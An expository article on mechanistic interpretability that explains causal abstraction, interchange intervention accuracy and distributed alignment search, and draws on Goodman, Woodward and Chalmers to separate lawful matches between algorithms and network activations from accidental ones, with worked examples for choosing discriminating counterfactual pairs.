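# Accidental and lawful matches between algorithms and neural network activations

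## How an algorithm is matched to a network's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. The numbers that the neurons take on for a given input are the network's activations. Anyone with access to the network can read and overwrite every activation, but a list of several thousand numbers explains very little about how the network arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for better explanations inside the network. Its researchers often propose that a network carries out a short algorithm that a person could write down, and they support the proposal by matching each quantity in the algorithm to some part of the activations. A match is lawful if it also holds for inputs and experiments that were not used to find it, and accidental if it is a product of the inputs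 the researchers happened to try.

Most of this work rests on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal system faithfully summarizes a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of it for neural networks.

### Causal models and mapping claims

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and mechanisms, which are functions that compute each variable's value from the values of others. For example, an algorithm that adds three numbers can have inputs x, y and z, an intermediate variable S with the mechanism x + y, and an output with the mechanism S + z. In an intervention, the experimenter overrides a variable's mechanism by setting the variable to a chosen value, then lets everything downstream run as usual. On the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. If the experimenter sets S to 9, the output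 becomes 12, although no input has changed.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the neurons, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums that connect them. Saying that a network carries out an algorithm then means that interventions on the algorithm's small, readable causal model should have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network's large, opaque one.

To say which interventions correspond, a researcher needs an algorithm, a site for each of its variables, and an alignment map. The quantities inside the algorithm, such as S, are its high-level variables. A site is the part of the network (some neurons, a layer, or a subspace of a layer) whose activations supposedly carry one of these variables. The alignment map is a function that translates activations into values of the high-level variables, so that one pattern of activations at a site means "9"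 and another means "3". Researchers usually choose the algorithm first and then search for sites, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

Geiger and colleagues build the map for the internal sites from the network's own runs rather than writing it by hand. They map the activations a site takes on for each input to the value that the algorithm computes for the same input. If two inputs produce identical activations at the site but different values of the variable, no such map exists and the claim is false. The map is undefined for activation patterns that no input produces, so tests built this way check something weaker than full causal abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines this weaker relation separately as "interchange abstraction".

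Probing, a simpler method than intervention, checks whether the activations at a site predict the value of the algorithm's variable. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) object that probing measures only correlation, and they construct a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. An intervention avoids this problem because it changes the activations at the site and records how the output responds.

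### The hierarchical equality task

The standard test case is hierarchical equality, a task with a long history in psychology as a test of relational reasoning. The input is four objects and the correct output is the truth value of

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

The output is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, Y1 for "the first two items are equal" and Y2 for "the last two items are equal", and then compares them. Other algorithms also solve the task. One computes only Y1 and does the rest in a single step, and another carries the identity of the first item through to the last step and computes everything there. All of these algorithms give the same output on every input and differ only in their intermediate steps, so testing inputs against outputs cannot tell them apart.

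An interchange intervention tests whether the steps between a network's input and output match those of the algorithm. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations at one site with those the source input produces there. The experimenter then makes the equivalent replacement in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

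In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). In the algorithm, the base gives Y1 = True and Y2 = False, so the output is False. The source gives Y1 = False and Y2 = True, so the output is also False. Copying Y2 from the source into the base run makes both variables True, which changes the output to True. Both original runs output False, so a network cannot pass this test just by repeating one of its earlier outputs.

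The network used in the comparison is small and hand-built. Each shape enters as a pair of numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for the pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for the square, and (0.682, 0.333) for the triangle. The first hidden layer has eight neurons. Four of them receive only the first two shapes and are the site for Y1. The other four receive only the last two shapes and are the site for Y2.

Such a layer can simply subtract. Suppose two of the Y2 neurons compute the third shape's numbers minus the fourth's, the other two compute the fourth's minus the third's, and every neuron replaces a negative result with zero. All four are then at zero when the shapes are equal, and at least one is above zero when they differ. The Y1 neurons do the same for the first two shapes, and the later layers output True when both sites are at zero or both have a neuron above zero. On the base input, triangle minus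 square is (1.494, −0.123), so the Y2 values are 1.494, 0, 0 and 0.123. On the source input, all four are 0. Copying these zeros into the base run, where the Y1 neurons are already at zero, makes the output True, as the algorithm predicts.

With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so each variable has 81² = 6,561 pairs of base and source. When two different sources supply Y1 and Y2, there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that their handmade network agrees with the algorithm in every case.

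### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm everywhere, so researchers report a score. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested pairs on which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\big]$$

Here b is a base and s is a source. A(b, s) is the algorithm's output on b when the variable takes its value from s, N(b, s) is the network's output on b after the corresponding swap at the site, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

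Suppose one researcher proposes all four Y2 neurons in the subtracting network as the site for Y2, and another proposes only the two that compute the third shape minus the fourth. Both test the same five pairs (P is pentagon, S square, T triangle).

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Network, four neurons swapped | Network, two neurons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P P T S | S P T T | True | True | False |
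| S S T P | P T S S | True | True | True |
| P S T T | T T S P | True | True | True |
| S S P P | P T T S | False | False | False |
| T S P P | S P T T | False | False | False |

The four-neuron site scores 5/5 = 1.0 and the two-neuron site 4/5 = 0.8. In the first row, the smaller swap leaves the value 0.123 from the base run in place, so the later layers still compute that the last two shapes differ. If the square in that base is replaced with a pentagon, the unswapped neurons are already at zero, and the two-neuron site also scores 1.0. Over all 6,561 pairs, the two-neuron site agrees with the algorithm on 5,022, an IIA of 0.77.

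### Learning the site

We know where to look for a variable in the handmade network, but in a trained network a variable may have no neurons to itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem this causes with a tiny example. The task is to output True when two inputs p and q are both 1. The network has two hidden neurons, which together hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees: H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q. It outputs True when H1 + H2 exceeds 1.8, which gives the right result on all four inputs.

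We can test whether H1 carries p using the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying p from the source turns the base into (1, 1), so the algorithm outputs True. In the network, H1 takes the value 0.60 from the source while H2 stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs False. The match fails, even though the network is perfect at its task, because each neuron mixes both inputs. If we rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, the first new axis is exactly p and the second is exactly q. The site for p is therefore a direction that runs across both neurons, and swapping the value along it gives a sum of 1.88 and the output True.

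Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The researcher picks a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that the site may occupy. DAS starts from some rotation of the layer, performs swaps on many training pairs within the first k rotated coordinates, rotates back, and lets the network finish its run. It then measures how far the network's output lies from the output that the algorithm prescribes, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, that is, in many small steps that each reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and so does the algorithm; only the rotation changes. If P is the projection onto the k-dimensional subspace, and h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on base and source, the swap replaces h_b with

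$$h_b + P(h_s - h_b).$$

Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that swapping whole neurons is the special case in which the rotation does nothing. Since the swap depends only on the subspace, implementations can save effort by learning just its k directions. The implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does this.

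DAS gave a large gain on hierarchical equality. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with sixteen neurons per layer to perfect accuracy and looked for Y1 and Y2 in its first hidden layer. A search over groups of whole neurons reached an IIA of 0.60, the neuron-aligned site closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73, and DAS reached 1.00. The algorithm that carries the first object's identity stayed near 0.5 in every layer, which is chance level for a balanced set. The algorithm with Y1 alone reached 0.90, and 0.99 in a network twice as wide. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the same pairs used to fit the rotation, so they show that a good rotation exists for those pairs but not how well it works on others.

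DAS can also fail to find anything. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry digit in two versions of a language model working on four-digit arithmetic. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. A success is meaningful partly because the search could have failed, and that possibility depends on limiting the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, a map without such limits can match any algorithm to any network.

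### From tested pairs to untested ones

Experiments on language models often use indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in the small language model GPT-2 in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Sutter and colleagues test an algorithm for this task that has a single high-level variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB (A and B …, A gave to B) or ABBA.

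There are too many pairs of base and source to test this algorithm on all of them. Wang and colleagues generate their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. With 100 names to choose from, the templates and names alone give 148,500 sentences and about 22 billion pairs. In the networks trained on hierarchical equality, the objects are vectors of real numbers, so there are infinitely many pairs.

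The definition, however, requires agreement on every pair. Geiger and colleagues stated in 2021 that the conclusion follows if the two outputs agree for every base and every source. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method calls a single successful swap "a piece of evidence". Later papers sometimes make stronger claims. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) says that a high IIA "means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) takes an intermediate view, treating IIA as an estimate from a random sample, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. That margin applies only to further pairs drawn in the same way from the same collection, not to a new template or a kind of sentence that the collection never contained. The two-neuron site above had a perfect score on its five pairs once a single shape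 had changed. What can we conclude about untested pairs from a high IIA on a finite set?

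## What separates an accidental match from a lawful one

Philosophers argued about this question for decades before anyone asked it about neural networks. Their version concerns generalizations and the instances that support them.

### Accidental and lawlike generalizations

Nelson Goodman gave the classic statement of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to think that other pieces do too, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think that the other men are. Yet "all copper conducts electricity" and "all the men in this room are third sons" have the same grammatical form, and both may be true. Goodman called generalizations like the one about copper lawlike and held that only these gain support from their instances. The claim about third sons is accidental, so we can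 establish it only by asking every man in the room.

Lawlike generalizations also support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. For example, a piece of copper that nobody ever wired to a battery would have conducted electricity if somebody had. Accidental generalizations don't support such claims. Goodman imagined having only silver coins in one pocket on VE Day, but it doesn't follow that a penny would have been silver if it had been in that pocket.

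Inferring from a high IIA that a site carries Y1 is a generalization from instances in this sense. The success of 500 swaps gives us reason to expect a 501st only if "this site carries Y1" is more like the claim about copper than the claim about the third sons, and we cannot tell which from the 500 successes alone. Goodman's own criterion was to trust generalizations stated in terms that people have long used in making predictions. That is little help with a rotation that gradient descent has just found, because it has no track record.

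The philosopher James Woodward offers a criterion that an experimenter can use. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he calls a generalization invariant if "it would continue to hold under a special sort of change", namely an intervention on the variables that the generalization relates. The standard illustration is a barometer. Falling air pressure both lowers the reading and brings on storms, so low readings and storms occur together. If an experimenter instead set the dial to a high or low reading chosen by a random number generator and fixed it there, the readings would no longer correlate with the weather.

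Only some ways of changing the reading would have exposed this. Woodward requires that an intervention on X, used to test whether X affects Y, change X in a way that would change Y if the claim were true, influence Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. Someone who lowers the reading by lowering the air pressure breaks the last two conditions, and will keep seeing storms just as if the false claim were true.

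The barometer also shows why support for counterfactuals is too loose a standard on its own. In one sense, "if the reading were falling, a storm would occur" is true, because we naturally imagine the reading falling for the usual reason. Woodward calls this interpretation passive. On the active interpretation, an intervention makes the reading fall, and the statement is false. Causal explanations need counterfactuals that are true on the active interpretation.

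An accidental generalization can be very stable under changes in background conditions. Woodward adapts Goodman's pocket example to the claim that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes. This would have held whatever the position of Mars, the leadership of China or the barometric pressure in Paris. It fails only under a change to the variable it is about, such as adding a penny to the pocket, because being in the pocket doesn't turn a penny into a dime. In the same way, a match on sentences about Mary and John may hold on ten thousand further sentences with different shops and different gifts. If the algorithm's variable concerns the order of the names, the shops and gifts are background conditions, so holding across them is weak evidence that the match is lawful.

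Woodward also rejects a strict division between laws and accidents. Invariance comes in degrees and has a domain, the range of changes over which the relation holds. A generalization that has exceptions outside its domain can still explain what happens inside it. Lawful matches between algorithms and networks are lawful in this weaker sense. For example, a site may carry a variable in short sentences but not in long ones. The claim about short sentences still holds, provided that interventions on the variable have the predicted effect in those sentences.

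### Putnam's rock

Matching a computation to a physical system raises a problem that coins and barometers do not, because somebody has to choose the mapping. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that if the mapping can be chosen freely, every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

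Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock passes through physical states s1 to s7 in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because the signals reaching it from its surroundings keep changing. If we define a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Grouping the rock's states differently would match it to any other automaton of this kind. So if running the right program were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one.

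Chalmers objects to what the groupings leave out, not to their being unnatural, because he thinks nobody has an objective standard of naturalness that would support that complaint. Had conditions around the rock been slightly different at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group, so even the transitions that did occur are not dependable. An automaton's table also usually contains rules for states that a given run never reaches, such as "from C, go to D", and Putnam's construction provides no physical counterpart for C. Chalmers requires the connection between states to be "reliable or lawful, and not simply a matter of happenstance". The rock and the automaton share only a trace, which is the series of states in one run.

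Some philosophers think that a trace is enough. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker result that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing its program. The dispute is about minds, where the position has some appeal. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that blocking an idle connection in a system could hardly change its conscious experience. But a finite set of swaps is only a finite set of traces, and predicting what a network will do on the next input requires knowing about transitions that have not yet happened.

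Chalmers shows that supporting counterfactuals is easier than it sounds. The rock needs only a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where somebody sets it. Each dial position then starts a separate sequence of physical states, and we can assign one of these sequences to a run that begins in C. "If it were in C, it would go to D" is then true, as is every other conditional in the table.

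Automata that receive inputs are harder to match without doing their computation, but a system with a dial and a record of all its past inputs can do so. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine is given a recorder and a dial, it implements the prime tester under a suitable grouping of its states. The mapping holds for every possible series of inputs, even though nothing in the machine tests for primes.

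Chalmers attributes accidental matches to treating each state as a single unit. Real computations have states with parts, so he requires each part to occupy its own region of the system, and the transitions to be correct for every combination of the parts' values. Interchange interventions test something similar, since each swap combines parts of two runs. A system in which each of three parts records the previous state of all three would still meet Chalmers's requirements, although it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred. Chalmers suggests adding a "uniformity" clause, which would require a single mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to define it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) observe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the problem has since returned, because the theorem of Sutter and colleagues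 is in effect a stronger version of Putnam's argument.

### The equal-inputs puzzle

Putnam's mappings are obviously absurd. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a match that has the cause wrong even though its mapping is about as simple as a mapping can be and every permitted intervention succeeds.

The low-level model has five variables, each of which is 0 or 1. X1 and X2 are inputs. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3:

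$$X_1 \to X_3 \to X_5, \qquad X_2 \to X_4.$$

Plainly X1 determines the output and X2 is irrelevant. The proposed algorithm is a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, in which each variable copies the one before it. A sensible researcher would match Y1 to X1. The post matches Y1 to X2 instead, Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, so that the alignment map is

$$\tau(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5) = (x_2, x_3, x_5).$$

Only two inputs occur, (0,0) and (1,1). Under the post's definition of abstraction, every intervention on a single intermediate variable of the algorithm must have a counterpart in the low-level model that gives the same results on both inputs. Y2 is the only intermediate variable. Setting it to 0 or 1 corresponds to setting X3 to the same value, and doing nothing to the algorithm corresponds to doing nothing to the low-level model. No permitted intervention sets X2 while leaving X1 alone. According to a footnote,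 readers who find this odd can think of (X1, X2) as one variable with two possible values.

The first six rows below are the complete test. The last two add the inputs that never occur.

| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | Low-level result (X1 to X5) | Translated by τ | Algorithm (Y1, Y2, Y3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| (0,0) | X3 := 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
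| (0,0) | X3 := 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| (1,1) | none | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| (1,1) | X3 := 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| (1,1) | X3 := 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| (1,0) | none | 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 |
| (0,1) | none | 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |

The wrong match passes all six tests but fails when the two inputs differ. Even with different inputs, setting X3 by hand would not have revealed the mistake. On the input (1,0) with X3 set to 0, both sides give 0 0 0, because the intervention overrides whatever X3 received from the inputs. The post suggests that one of the formal definitions from Geiger and colleagues has the same defect.

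Site X3 carries X1, but the researcher has labelled it as carrying X2. After a swap at X3, the network outputs the source's first input, s1, while the algorithm predicts its second, s2, so the two agree exactly when s1 = s2. IIA is therefore the share of sources whose two inputs are equal. With only (0,0) and (1,1) as bases and sources, all four pairs succeed and IIA is 100%. With all four input combinations in both roles, the eight pairs whose source is (0,0) or (1,1) succeed, the eight whose source is (0,1) or (1,0) fail, and IIA falls to 50%, which is chance level. If one source in twenty has unequal inputs, the wrong label scores 95%.

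The choice of bases makes no difference here. With all four inputs as bases but only (0,0) and (1,1) as sources, all eight pairs succeed. A test set can therefore include the revealing inputs and still miss the problem if it uses them only as bases.

According to the post, a match that holds only when the inputs are equal doesn't serve the purpose of mechanistic interpretability, even if the inputs really are always equal and the two models therefore never disagree. Finding that a network adds its two inputs lets a researcher predict its output for numbers nobody has tried. But a researcher who concludes that X2 drives this network's output will predict wrongly the first time X1 and X2 differ.

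As a compromise, a commenter under the post proposed allowing explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, as long as each states its condition, which here would be "x_1=x_2". The commenter argued that networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but break on adversarial ones (inputs constructed to make them fail), and that we want to be able to explain the typical behavior of such networks. The author agreed that the algorithm makes correct predictions under that condition, but denied that it is a good mechanistic explanation on those inputs.

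This seems right, and Woodward's conditions help explain why. Moving from (0,0) to (1,1) changes X2, but it also changes X1, which is another cause of the output. This is like lowering a barometer's reading by lowering the air pressure. "If X2 had been 1, the output would have been 1" is true on the passive reading and false on the active one. The condition x1 = x2 leaves no way to change X2 alone, so it excludes exactly the interventions that would distinguish the two readings. An ordinary restriction still leaves room for intervention. If a gas law holds only at moderate pressures, for example, we can still heat the gas within that range and watch it respond.

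Still, the commenter's proposal is worth adopting as a habit, because a published condition shows later researchers where to look for failures. A match that needs a condition is also somewhat suspect when a rival match, such as Y1 to X1, needs none.

### Why no finite set of tests is enough

The same discussion contains a more general argument. Suppose that an algorithm matches a network on inputs numbered 1 to n. Then there is another network that behaves identically on all n inputs, under every intervention tested, and for which the match fails on input n + 1. The author's version of the construction changes only the mechanism F that computes the output:

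$$F^{+} = \begin{cases} F & \text{if the input is at most } n \\ x & \text{if the input is } n+1 \text{ or more} \end{cases}$$

Here x is any output that does not translate into the algorithm's answer for input n + 1. The researcher cannot tell from the tests which of the two networks they have.

A single added neuron is enough to do this. The handmade equality network agreed with its algorithm in every case possible with its three shapes. We can add a neuron to the first hidden layer that subtracts 0.7 from the first number of the first shape and replaces a negative result with zero. We can also connect it to the output so strongly that any value above zero forces the answer False. None of the three shapes has a first number above 0.682, so the new neuron stays at zero on every input and all the results stay the same. But if we then introduce a circle with the numbers (0.9, 0.1), the neuron's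 value is 0.2 on the input (circle, circle, pentagon, pentagon), and the network outputs False where the algorithm outputs True. The network is wrong on 40 of the 256 inputs possible with four shapes.

Goodman had made the same point about emeralds. Call a thing grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though the two claims imply different colors for all the other emeralds. The altered network raises the same problem, because the cases examined so far don't distinguish it from the original.

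The post remarks that "there is nothing surprising about this" and adds that people in mechanistic interpretability should think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. Several assumptions, some stronger than others, would block the argument. The simplest is that the tests covered every input the network will ever receive, which is feasible only for toy networks. A weaker assumption, on which any margin of error for IIA already relies, is that future inputs resemble the tested ones. This limits how often the match will fail but doesn't identify the inputs on which it will fail.

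One can also make assumptions about the network. The trick with the circle is impossible if every neuron was active at least once during the tests, which is easy to check. But even a neuron that was active throughout may behave differently when its inputs go beyond the tested range, so this check does not rule out every accidental match.

Most researchers probably rely implicitly on simplicity. There is no evident reason why training would produce a special exception for inputs that never came up. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that people and neural networks both generalize in ways that favor short descriptions, and a network with an exception clause needs a longer description than one without. They add that a network must also bring new inputs into the format that its algorithm works on. For example, a child who can tell whether two faces have the same expression can apply that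 skill to a pair of arrows only if the child first represents "up" and "down" in the form that the old procedure uses. Whether a network does this with new inputs is an empirical question.

Simplicity is a reasonable ground for ignoring grue networks, but it doesn't help with the equal-inputs puzzle, because a network that copies X1 is exactly as simple as one that copies X2. Telling the two networks apart requires an input where X1 and X2 differ.

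### The abstract invariance condition

The theory of causal abstraction has a formal counterpart to Woodward's invariance. Geiger, Harding and Icard define an exact transformation by the equation

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

L is the low-level model (the network), H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on L, and ω(i) is its translation into an intervention on H. The condition is that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Two models that meet this condition imply "all the same hypothetical statements" as well as the same facts.

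Now suppose that two different low-level interventions, i and j, translate to the same high-level one. The right-hand side of the equation is then the same for both, so the left-hand side must be too. Low-level interventions with the same translation must have the same effect, at least as far as the alignment map can see. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state a requirement of this kind as the abstract invariance condition. Write v and v′ for two complete states of the low-level model, u for background factors outside it, and F for one application of all its mechanisms. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is that for every u,

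$$\text{if } \tau(v) = \tau(v'), \text{ then } \tau(F(v,u)) = \tau(F(v',u)).$$

The wrong match in the equal-inputs puzzle violates this condition. The states (0,0,0,0,0) and (1,0,0,0,0) differ only in X1, which τ ignores, so both translate to (0,0,0). But X3 copies X1, so one step later X3 is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the same high-level state has two different futures. If (0,0) and (1,1) are the only inputs, the second state cannot occur and each value of Y1 corresponds to just one pair of inputs, so the violation is not visible.

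Xia and Bareinboim take their examples from ordinary statistics. In one, a nutritionist adds two kinds of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, into a single total. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind went up.

In their insurance example, two cheap plans and one expensive plan are on sale. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under the first cheap plan and 0.1 under the second, but an analyst groups both as "cheap". Of the cheap plans that company 1 sells, 80% are the first, so its cheap plans pay out with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Company 2 has the opposite mix, so its cheap plans pay out with probability 0.26. An analyst with data from company 1 alone could keep confirming that "cheap plans usually pay" on more of that company's customers. The generalization would still fail at company 2, where the plans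 work the same way and only the mix differs.

Xia and Bareinboim propose to keep such descriptions by letting "cheap" stand for a probability distribution over the plans it covers, which makes the high-level model well defined again. The model's predictions then depend on that distribution, so an analyst who applies them to a new population needs to know the distribution there.

They also note that people who simplify a system usually assume the condition, because they rarely know the true mechanisms well enough to check it. Neural network researchers can check it more easily, because they can read every mechanism and set every activation. In the handmade equality network, "the last two shapes differ" covers six patterns at the Y2 site, one for each ordered pair of different shapes. An experimenter can copy each of the six into the same base run and compare the outputs. They agree because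 the later layers respond only to whether any neuron is above zero. But if every source with an unequal last pair had ended in a triangle followed by a square, the experiment would have tested only one of the six patterns, and the experimenter would have been guessing that the other five agreed.

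## Choosing counterfactual pairs that tell rival variables apart

A swap can expose a wrong label only if the right and wrong labels predict different outputs after the swap. The test in the equal-inputs puzzle contained no such swap. Researchers can find gaps like this before they run the network, because the algorithm and its rivals are short programs that generate the predictions.

### Discriminating pairs and the discrimination rate

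The procedure has four steps.

1. List the rival variables that the site might carry. Besides the proposed variable, the list should include the inputs that determine it, the other intermediate variables, the final output, and nothing at all.
2. For every available pair of base and source (or a large random sample of them), compute the output that each rival predicts after the swap.
3. Mark the pairs on which two rivals predict different outputs. These are the discriminating pairs for those two rivals.
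4. Build the test set so that it contains enough discriminating pairs for every two rivals worth separating, and only then run the swaps on the network.

"Nothing at all" means that the site has no effect on the output. If so, the network will give its ordinary answer to the base input whatever the source input is.

The discrimination rate D of two rivals is the share of pairs in the test set on which they disagree:

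$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[R_1(b_i, s_i) \neq R_2(b_i, s_i)\big]$$

R₁(b, s) is the output that the first rival predicts when the site's value in base b comes from source s, and R₂(b, s) is the prediction of the second. Suppose a researcher proposes R₁, but R₂ is true and its predictions hold exactly. The network then agrees with R₁ on just those pairs where the two rivals agree, so the wrong hypothesis scores

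$$\text{IIA} = 1 - D.$$

In the equal-inputs puzzle with one unequal source in twenty, D was 0.05, so the wrong label scored 95%. Real networks rarely match R₂ exactly. If the network departs from R₂ on a share e of the pairs, the score of R₁ can differ from 1 − D by at most e.

This calculation uses only predicted outputs, so two rivals that predict the same output for every possible pair have D = 0 in every test set. For example, swapping a whole site cannot distinguish "this site carries the final answer" from "this site carries the entire input", because copying either one into the base run produces the source's answer. Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA also ignores an algorithm's variables and mechanisms beyond the output it gives after a swap.

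### A worked example with three variables

Consider a task with three true-or-false inputs and the output

$$y = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3.$$

The inputs are independent, and each is true half the time. The variable a stands for "o1 and o2", which is true a quarter of the time. One site in the network carries o3. The network stores a elsewhere and combines the two in its last step. A researcher finds the site that carries o3 and wrongly labels it y. Researchers have trained a network on this task, but the figures below come from arithmetic rather than an experiment.

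After a swap, the label y predicts the source's output, which is "a or o3" with both values taken from the source. The network takes only o3 from the source and keeps the base's a. With subscripts for base and source, the two outputs are

$$\text{label } y:\ a_s \text{ or } o_{3,s} \qquad\qquad \text{network}:\ a_b \text{ or } o_{3,s}.$$

If the source's o3 is true, both outputs are True. If it is false, which happens half the time, the label predicts the source's a and the network outputs the base's a. These differ when exactly one of them is true, which has probability

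$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac38.$$

The discrimination rate is therefore

$$D = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38 = \tfrac{3}{16},$$

and the false label scores 1 − 3/16 = 13/16, or 81%.

We can check this by counting. The 8 inputs give 64 pairs of base and source, and 12 of those pairs are discriminating. These 12 fall into two groups.

| Base | Source | Label y predicts | Network outputs | Pairs |
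|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o2 both true | o3 false, o1 and o2 not both true | False | True | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| o1 and o2 not both true | o1 and o2 both true, o3 false | True | False | 6 × 1 = 6 |

Both groups need an input in which o1 and o2 are both true. If the researcher's inputs never include one, D is 0 and the false label scores 100%. The label scores 0% on the 12 discriminating pairs alone, and 50% on a test set in which half the pairs are discriminating. These tests differ only in which pairs they use.

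Testing on those 12 pairs alone would be a mistake, though. Suppose the researcher relabels the site as o3 and repeats the test, but this time the site is idle. An idle site leaves the base's output in place, which agrees with the o3 prediction on all 6 pairs in the first group and 3 of the 6 in the second, so the site would score 75% as o3. Which pairs discriminate depends on which two rivals are being compared. The number of discriminating pairs out of 64 for each comparison is as follows.

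| | o3 | o1 and o2 | Nothing (idle site) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 12 | 24 | 30 |
| **o3** | | 30 | 24 |
| **o1 and o2** | | | 12 |

The output has only two values, so no single pair can separate all four rival variables, and a good test set has to mix several kinds of pairs. Tasks with many possible answers are easier because one pair can produce a different prediction for each variable.

### Common faults in a set of pairs

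**Correlated variables.** In many collections of inputs, two variables nearly always have the same value. For example, if o1 and o2 are both true in only one input in twenty, o3 and y nearly always match. D then falls to ½ × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the false label scores 95%.

However, correlation between the variables is not a reliable guide to D. A researcher can make o3 and y coincide on every input in two ways, and a probe could not tell them apart in either case. The first is to use only inputs in which o1 and o2 are not both true, which makes D 0. The second is to have the generator always set o3 equal to "o1 and o2". In this case, a base with all three variables true and a source with o3 false still separate o3 from y, because the network keeps "o1 and o2" from the base and outputs True, while the label y predicts False. A quarter of bases and three quarters of sources meet these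 conditions, so D is again 3/16.

In the second case, unlike in the first, the part of the network outside the site still varies from base to base. However, these swaps put the network into a state that no input produces, with "o1 and o2" true and o3 false, and it may behave oddly there. In practice, it is better to compute D from the pairs than to guess it from the correlations.

When the algorithm predicts that a swap will leave the answer unchanged, a site that has no effect on the output passes the test. If the researcher proposes "o1 and o2" as the variable, the algorithm predicts no change on 52 of the 64 pairs, so such a site scores 81%. For the label y, the algorithm predicts no change on 34 pairs, so the site scores 53%. These pairs are useful as controls, but a score that combines them with other pairs is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports how many there are.

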